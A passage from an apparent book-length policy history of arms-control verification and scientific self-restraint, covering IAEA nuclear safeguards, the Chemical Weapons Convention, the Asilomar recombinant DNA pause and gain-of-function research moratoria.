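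While the politicians waited, the case for a bomb weakened. A weapons program would have taken money from aircraft and ships, so the services that wanted them lost interest. Officers came to think a Swedish bomb might attract a Soviet attack, and many assumed the United States would help in a war anyway. American companies also offered reactors and cheap enriched uranium, which made Sweden's own reactors look like a poor investment. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining weapons-related work by 1972.

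Moral opposition mattered in Sweden mostly because it delayed a decision while other reasons to abstain from nuclear weapons accumulated. The country has now gone without them for more than half a century, with little apparent disadvantage.

### South Africa dismantles finished weapons

From the late 1970s, South Africa produced highly enriched uranium at a plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, and by 1989 it had six complete nuclear bombs and parts for a seventh. The government feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola, where Cuba had sent tens of thousands of troops, and it had few allies that might help. It planned to reveal the bombs privately to Western governments in a crisis, hoping they would intervene.

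F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the programme closed. He later said that Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was about to become independent and the Cold War was ending, so the weapons had lost their purpose and stood in the way of normal relations with other countries. Many observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a future government led by the African National Congress, and the timing fits both explanations.

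During 1990 and 1991 South African engineers took the country's nuclear bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning that it had ever had a bomb. President de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993.

IAEA inspectors began work in late 1991. They could easily measure the uranium that South Africa declared, but finding out whether the country had declared all of it was much harder. The inspectors went through years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much it could have produced. They compared the result with the uranium that went in and the waste that came out. The first calculation suggested that some uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, was missing. Further work on the waste brought the figures close enough for the agency to consider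 them consistent.

After de Klerk's announcement, weapons specialists joined the team. They examined leftover bomb components, traced the uranium from each device through the surviving records, interviewed the staff and watched workers fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. South Africa let them visit any site they asked to see. The agency found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, though it acknowledged that nobody can be certain such a declaration is complete in a country that has handled nuclear material for decades. The evidence for South Africa's account is strong because several independent records agreed and because the government wanted inspectors to believe it.

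Inspectors used the same methods in North Korea, where the government did not cooperate. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. Inspectors' samples contained plutonium of different ages, so it had done this several times. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration early, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing North Korea to comply.

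### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A state lists its nuclear material, gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it, and reports every later change. Inspectors then check the books much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each plant and each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

Accounting for nuclear material is easy at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. At a plant that dissolves fuel or turns uranium into gas, the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse the material, and every measurement has some error.

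Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. If an inspector measures and seals a container and the seal is still intact a few months later, nobody has to measure the contents again. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If that continuity is lost, they have to rebuild the account from the beginning.

Until 1991 this system dealt almost entirely with material that states had declared. Iraq took advantage of this by secretly building calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, while inspectors regularly visited its declared uranium and found it in order. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes an early hint. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and asked how physicists had built a particular large magnet. The physicist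 who answered him saw nothing unusual in the questions, since the information was in the published literature, but Gsponer, who worked on the same experiment, concluded that Iraq wanted calutrons. The book is openly hostile to Western governments, and its claim that they found the Iraqi programme useful is speculative, but inspectors did find calutrons in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

The agency responded by looking for things that states had not declared. Inspectors began wiping surfaces with cotton cloths and sending the dust to laboratories, which can identify enriched uranium or plutonium from single microscopic particles. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that about 140 states now have in force. These states report on uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also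 visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

### What the accounts cannot show

The largest reprocessing plants can extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. If measurement uncertainty is 1%, a plant's annual plutonium account is uncertain by 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so 80 kg would be enough for ten.

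Suppose the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of a typical error, and the agency is willing to accuse an honest plant in one year out of twenty. It then has to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs, before the agency had a 95% chance of detecting the loss.

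More frequent accounts help somewhat. In one month the plant handles 667 kg, and 1% of that is under 7 kg. With the same 5% rule, inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing if 8 kg went missing in a single month. But with twelve accounts a year, an honest plant would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also spread the 8 kg over a year by taking two-thirds of a kilogram each month. And if the errors come from a badly calibrated instrument, they are all in the same direction, and the annual uncertainty is still 80 kg.

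Accounting alone therefore cannot safeguard a plant of this size. The agency also has to keep inspectors there almost permanently and use cameras, its own instruments and sensors on the tanks. The alternative is to have very few such plants, or none under national control, as the consultants behind the Baruch Plan recommended in 1946.

### Iran without inspections

In Iran, the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The stock contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, and the agency treats 25 kg as enough for a bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs before any losses in further enrichment. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later.

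Inspectors left Iran at the end of June 2025. Iran agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September and cancelled them in November, according to the latest IAEA report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. By then inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). Another war began on 28 February 2026. In June Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but five months later no inspector had returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station.

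The agency does not know where the enriched uranium is, or the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to see the plant on the day the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and in November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's inability to verify this does not show that Iran is building a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the 440.9 kg figure is an old estimate that nobody can update.

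Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the agency condemns the attacks. It also argues that inspectors' information could help its enemies choose targets. This argument is reported in both a hostile editorial, The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), and a sympathetic commentary, Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. The editorial replies that openness is the best protection against attack. Iran may be hiding something, but because two governments have bombed its nuclear sites, it would have reason to fear inspections even if it were hiding nothing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from its refusal whether it is hiding something.

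### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is the most ambitious attempt to eliminate a whole class of weapons through inspection. It bans them for everyone, including the great powers, and unlike the biological convention it has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both conventions define what is forbidden by its purpose, but the chemical convention also lists specific chemicals that states must declare, and inspectors visit the factories that make them.

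Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. This was 16 years later than diplomats had first planned, largely because burning or neutralising old shells safely is slow and expensive. The eight countries gave up weapons they had already built, in the largest verified disposal of a type of weapon in history.

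Inspectors could count what states declared, as in pre-war Iraq, but had much more trouble with what states did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW soon found gaps in the declaration, which Syria kept amending, and its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might be linked to the old programme. Although Syria's declaration was false, the removal and destruction of the declared chemicals put about 1,300 tonnes out of the government's reach during a civil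 war.

The Novichok nerve agents expose another gap. Soviet chemists developed them late in the Cold War, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, made the programme public in the early 1990s. The convention forbade the agents as weapons from the start, but they were not on its lists, so nobody routinely looked for them. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later someone used a Novichok agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members added the agents to the lists in 2019.

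The convention lets any member with such suspicions request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends inspectors at short notice to any place in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested such an inspection. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused, even though the accused would have had some time to remove evidence. The accused might also respond with a challenge of its own. Because the procedure goes unused, it probably deters little.

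### Why inspections can reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a country that wants to prove its innocence often refuses closer inspection. An inspector who can see whether a base contains banned weapons can also see how to attack it. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to build more arms of its own. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Joy, by contrast, thought verification was as hard as telling forbidden work from legitimate work, which implies that an innocent country should let inspectors look more closely.

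In their model, side B could secretly arm and side A watches. In each period an attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let G be what B would gain from success, compared with being caught and punished, and let S be the value that both sides save by having an agreement, which A can use to reward B for keeping it. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, B will keep the agreement if

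[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the attempt or because B ends up armed. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The faster a country could build the weapon, the more closely others have to watch it. For example, if G is 100, S is 20, k is 1 and λ is 10%, A has to detect at least 39% of failed attempts. If λ is 20% and nothing else changes, A has to detect at least 94%.

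The trade-off also limits how thorough inspections can be. Suppose that inspections that detect 60% or more of attempts would reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the agreement. Any detection rate between 39% and 60% would then satisfy both sides if the weapon were the slower one, but no rate would satisfy both if it were the faster one.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the visits it blocked were to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that concealed weapons and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried about this. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons. The recordings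 are good evidence of his fear. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this is less certain because it assumes that the American government would have left him in power once it was sure he had disarmed.

Arms agreements are easier to reach when compliance can be checked without entering the other side's facilities. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship takes years to build and spies can see it in the dockyard. Where inspections are necessary, they can be designed to reveal fewer secrets. American negotiators of the 1987 treaty that abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They settled for much narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet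 factory gate that could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. New technology does not always protect secrets in this way. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve espionage as well as monitoring.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. Besides distinguishability, they consider integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more widely a technology is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will come across. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both measures, splitting some by period.

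| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles from 1970: limits agreed | Warships: limits agreed, checked mostly by intelligence |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear material: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: almost no working agreements |

Inspection of nuclear material is in some ways a surprising success. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so by Joy's measure alone we would expect inspection to fail. But nuclear plants are few, expensive and separate from the rest of the economy, and inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or its drug companies. West German officials who worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would spy on them were concerned about nuclear industry secrets and did not mention the army. Chemical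 weapons are an intermediate case, since few soldiers handle them but chemical companies are everywhere. The companies accepted inspections after pressing for limits to protect their trade secrets.

The theory fits the record well, though Vaynman and Volpe already knew which agreements had succeeded when they rated the technologies, and some of the groups contain only a few cases. A technology's rating can also change. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets did not, which made limits much easier to check. Limits on biology have become harder to check as it has spread from a specialised field to thousands of companies and hospitals.

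### Research is harder to police than production

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production requires large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Designing and assembling a weapon takes little space, can be done at any of many military bases, and looks from outside like ordinary work with explosives. To enforce a ban on weapon-making, inspectors would have to search many more places, and more sensitive ones, for a smaller chance of finding anything. This is why the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and why some proposals for artificial intelligence would count chips.

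Research is even harder to inspect, because much of it needs only people, computers and published papers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a rare attempt to restrict it. Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosions and not to develop certain detonators and neutron sources without approval. Two years later Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said his agency had limited means of checking these promises, and Russia argued that the agency had no authority to check them.

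The Security Council imposed a much broader ban on Iraq after the Gulf War. Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, forbade nuclear weapons and any related research or development facilities. In August, Resolution 707 ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activities except the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Resolution 715 then approved a long-term monitoring plan. Erkman and colleagues consider these resolutions a unique legal precedent because they defined for the first time which nuclear activities could lead to a weapon.

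The ban was easier to check because it was broad. Inspectors did not have to judge whether an experiment with uranium was meant for a power station or a bomb, because both were banned. But Iraq also lost the right to nuclear power and most nuclear science. As with the searches for biological weapons, the Security Council could impose these terms because Iraq was defeated and under sanctions.

As far as anyone has established, Iraq did not restart its nuclear weapons programme between 1991 and the invasion of 2003. But its scientists remained, and the government meant to resume its banned weapons work once sanctions ended, according to American investigators cited by Coe and Vaynman. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, had buried a set of drawings and key components in his garden in Baghdad. The inspectors never found them, and he handed them to American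 officials in 2003.

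## The pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. They had no inspectors and no power to punish anyone, whereas Iraq gave up nuclear research under inspection after losing a war. Most laboratories seem to have agreed, and people have since cited the episode as proof that scientists can restrain themselves.

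### Joining genes from different organisms

Recombinant DNA experiments rely on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. One of them, EcoRI, leaves short loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut in the same way, so a biologist can join a frog gene to bacterial DNA. The bacterial DNA is usually a plasmid, a small ring that bacteria copy as they multiply. Once a bacterium takes up a plasmid containing the frog gene, its descendants carry the gene too. Biologists could therefore make many copies of a single gene to study, and they hoped to make bacteria produce human proteins such as insulin.

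The standard laboratory bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut, where it can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy its genes in *E. coli*, and in June 1971 she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm, because escaped bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene into people.

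Berg saw no real danger at first but gave up the experiment within months. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, discovered how easily EcoRI could be used to join DNA. She made hybrids of SV40 and a plasmid, then destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, this left an opening for Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 1973 they used the new method to copy recombinant plasmids in bacteria. Later that year they copied frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, and Berg was upset to learn that his group had been beaten to it. Berg's unilateral restraint kept a tumour virus out of a gut bacterium but hardly delayed gene cloning.

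### The letter of July 1974

Boyer announced the first results at a conference in June 1973. They worried some of the younger scientists there, and the chairs asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) in *Science* on 26 July. Berg's co-signatories were Cohen, Boyer, Davis, David Baltimore, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

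They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the bacteria did not already have it
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" plans to join animal DNA to plasmids, so work like the frog experiment could continue. They admitted their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. To that end, they called for a federal advisory committee and an international meeting early the next year. The pause therefore had a clear purpose, which Herzog and Parson found missing from most proposals for a climate-engineering moratorium.

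The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed". This is plausible for academic biology. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and several of its developers signed the letter. A scientist who broke the pause would also have had to publish the experiment to get credit for it. But nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence is mostly that no breach became known.

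According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union had launched a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA before scientists met to discuss the pause. It is unclear whether its laboratories did any of the deferred experiments during the pause, but the Soviet government evidently did not intend to give up the technique.

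Some Europeans also doubted the Americans' motives. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain of a "closed shop" in which the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and would keep exploring them while everyone else waited. Weissmann did not vouch for this, and the signatories had promised to defer the same experiments themselves. Even so, they already had a lead, so the pause set them back less than it did laboratories just starting out.

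### From a pause to matched precautions

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and almost a third came from outside the United States. A few lawyers, some company scientists and 16 journalists also attended. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled that worry about the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most participants were more excited about the research (Michigan Public, 2025). Watson had signed the call for a pause but now opposed it, and he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were against the meeting making any declaration. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be sued if their organisms hurt someone, which made some participants more willing to accept rules.

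The organisers proposed letting most work resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the four-level scheme as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
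| **Low** | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals | Safest available bacteria, restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth |
| **Moderate** | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses | Weakened bacteria, gloves, air pressure lower than outside |
| **High** | Extending antibiotic resistance in the more virulent human pathogens | Airlocks, showers, filtered air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

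The most original precaution was to weaken the bacteria and plasmids so that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Physical barriers depend on careful staff, but weakened bacteria are safer even when somebody spills them. Because nobody could yet measure the risks, the organisers wanted to start with strict precautions and change them as evidence came in.

Biologists continued to defer three groups of experiments: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make potentially harmful products. This resembled what Kurzweil later called fine-grained relinquishment, since they gave up a short list of experiments but continued working in the field. Even those prohibitions applied only "at this time", with the bacteria and containment then available. Some participants had wanted to ban certain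 experiments under any circumstances, but Berg and Baltimore resisted.

### Guidelines backed by research money

On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on the scheme. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest pathogens. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

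A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre. At the EK2 standard, a spilled millilitre would leave about ten survivors and a 10-litre spill about 100,000. Weakened bacteria therefore greatly reduced the danger from small accidents, but a limit on volume still made sense.

The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, a serious threat because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. But it had no such power over private companies. Critics had pointed out this gap before the guidelines appeared, and Boyer had cofounded the company Genentech in April 1976.

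An early breach of the NIH rules occurred at UCSF, a publicly funded university. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, began copying rat insulin genes in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. According to Yi, the scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria before destroying them. The university investigated after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists racing to copy the insulin gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The episode is a reason for caution about the earlier compliance, because the same profession became less careful once there was a valuable prize.

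The rules also encouraged a safer method. They were strict about natural animal DNA because it might contain hidden viruses, and they required a P4 laboratory for copying human insulin DNA. Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene with no unknown fragments attached. By September 1978, bacteria were using it to make human insulin.

### The dispute in Cambridge

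When Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause and held public hearings. In July 1976, about two weeks after the federal guidelines came out, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work. It later extended the moratorium.

The city appointed a panel of residents, who heard testimony from both sides for several months. They recommended allowing P3 research under the federal guidelines with some additional safeguards. In February 1977 the council made this law, banned P4 work and applied the rules to private laboratories, which the NIH could not do. People outside the field had reached a conclusion close to the scientists' own, so public involvement did not necessarily lead to the ban some biologists had feared.

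Elsewhere the argument continued for years. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop experiments through the courts. He had issued the guidelines as NIH director and faced much of that pressure himself. Congress never passed a law on the research.

### Why the rules loosened

Within a few years most biologists had concluded that the feared accidents were very unlikely. K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, does not readily colonise the human gut. Scientists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium carrying a natural animal gene usually could not make the gene's product. In January 1978 virologists meeting in Ascot, England, concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and in most cases less risky.

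The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, sponsored one of the direct tests. Its researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, to other DNA and exposed mouse cells to the products. All were less infectious than polyoma DNA alone, most of them much less. This was evidence against one of the original fears, but only for one virus and in cultured cells.

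Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO's advisers wanted experiments on risk partly to get the rules relaxed, and that they used competition between countries as leverage. By late 1977 French authorities had approved a virus experiment in a P3 laboratory that would have required P4 in the United States. American newspapers reported that Europeans were already doing work that American scientists could not. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and suggested that those who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The evidence was good enough to support relaxation, and the bacteria have caused no known epidemic in the decades since. But rivalry made governments keener to act on that evidence, and would have pushed them to relax the rules even if the evidence had been worse.

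### What the organisers left out

At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. One working group had proposed calling for a treaty to ban genetically altered microbes for military use, but the organisers left this out of the statement they put to the meeting. Baltimore explained that some participants saw the question of forbidden experiments as a philosophical one about free inquiry. Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, did not attend.

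A line about weapons in the Asilomar statement would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later, already covered weapons made with the new technique, and the Soviet Union broke it anyway. Leaving weapons out did more to weaken the meeting as a precedent. The meeting settled how careful people could avoid accidents but barely touched deliberate misuse, which was central to Joy's argument.

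The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. The activist group Science for the People sent a document that most participants reportedly threw away. Mertz, whose experiment had started the controversy, believed society should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. She had left the field.

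Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had endorsed. Berg knew about the application before the meeting, but most participants did not. He feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) argues that wider knowledge of the patent would have made the attempt at self-regulation look self-serving. He also thinks the scientists accepted rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government. The historian Susan Wright goes further in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calling the conference "an inherently political event" meant to support an NIH decision to develop voluntary controls.

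The scientists postponed experiments they wanted to do, so their restraint was real even if they meant to avoid legislation. But that motive suggests that the threat of a law helped, which makes the case weaker evidence of what a profession will do when no government is paying attention.

### How much the case proves

The general pause lasted seven months, and scientists joined it expecting to resume their experiments. Some waited longer, because the NIH was still certifying plasmids in 1977, but the benefits were only postponed. At an earlier safety meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had objected that precautions would slow cancer research, and that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives the research would save. Joy was asking for a much greater sacrifice, the permanent loss of whatever a line of research might have produced.

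The field was also unusually easy to organise. Its few hundred scientists knew one another, read the same journals and depended largely on public money, so a letter could reach nearly all of them, and a funding agency could later discipline most of them. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can accept a short, specific pause under those conditions and use it to work out precautions. Little can be inferred from it about whether they would accept a permanent pause, or whether companies would join them.

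At the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, in February 2025, about 75 people held a "burial ceremony" for it on the beach, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) accepted that self-regulation may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run, but argued that it had ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

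About 300 participants from six continents attended the anniversary meeting, including many of the kinds of people missing in 1975, such as activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous communities. They could not agree on one statement, so the organisers published 27 "entreaties", each supported by roughly 30 or more people. One set of discussions covered mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants said little about risky virus experiments, although the organisers had put them on the agenda. The narrow group that met in 1975 had found it easier to agree, partly because it had excluded the hardest questions.

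Cobb, who attended, concluded that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial. The history of gene cloning supports this view. In 1974 Boyer signed a letter asking colleagues to wait, and less than two years later he had a company and investors.

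## Pauses in risky influenza and coronavirus research since 2012

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers promised to stop one kind of gain-of-function experiment for 60 days. Gain-of-function research here means experiments expected to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Like the gene-splicing pause of 1974, the influenza pause was voluntary and narrow, but it began after the most disputed experiments were finished. The United States has since paused funding for gain-of-function research, reviewed individual projects and, in July 2026, banned funding for such work.

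### The dispute over two papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In late 2011 *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers from two teams on altered versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. The NIH had funded both, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

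American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what to do. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that the board had no power over the journals but advised them to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed itself, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Members had come to think that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. The government had also failed to find a workable way to limit the full papers to people who needed them, a restriction Kurzweil and Joy had wanted for the 1918 influenza genome. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

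The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive export and required him to get a licence before sending it to the journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence. Neither country had a general policy on whether anyone should do such experiments, so by the time the argument began, the only decision left was whether to publish.

### Sixty days that lasted a year

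The 39 researchers, who included both papers' main authors, defended the work as safe and important but paused it because of the "intense public debate" and to give governments time to respond. They promised not to make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They extended the pause several times and ended it in January 2013.

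As in 1974, the scientists best able to do the work joined the pause, and no one is known to have broken it. They gave up little, because everyone expected to start again. Three leading researchers later called for the work to resume, saying that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. Scientists in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, still had to wait for American rules.

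On 21 February 2013, the American health department announced that it would fund experiments that made H5N1 transmissible among mammals only if they met seven conditions. The first was that the virus could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. Research on a pathogen that would never evolve naturally protects people against a disease that only the research could cause. Other conditions included that the research address an important public-health question, that there be no safer way to answer it, and that there be adequate protection against accidents and misuse.

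### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live samples of anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a culture of a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories could be relied on to avoid such errors.

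One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks, benefits and safer alternatives had been objectively assessed. Another, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely, and that its risks and benefits were hard to weigh accurately because its results were unpredictable.

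On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause covered all federal agencies and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

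The pause halted 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that the NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Since almost half the projects were exempted, the original definition seems to have covered a good deal of work that officials considered urgent. MERS researchers, for instance, had complained that they needed altered viruses to develop an animal model for testing vaccines and drugs.

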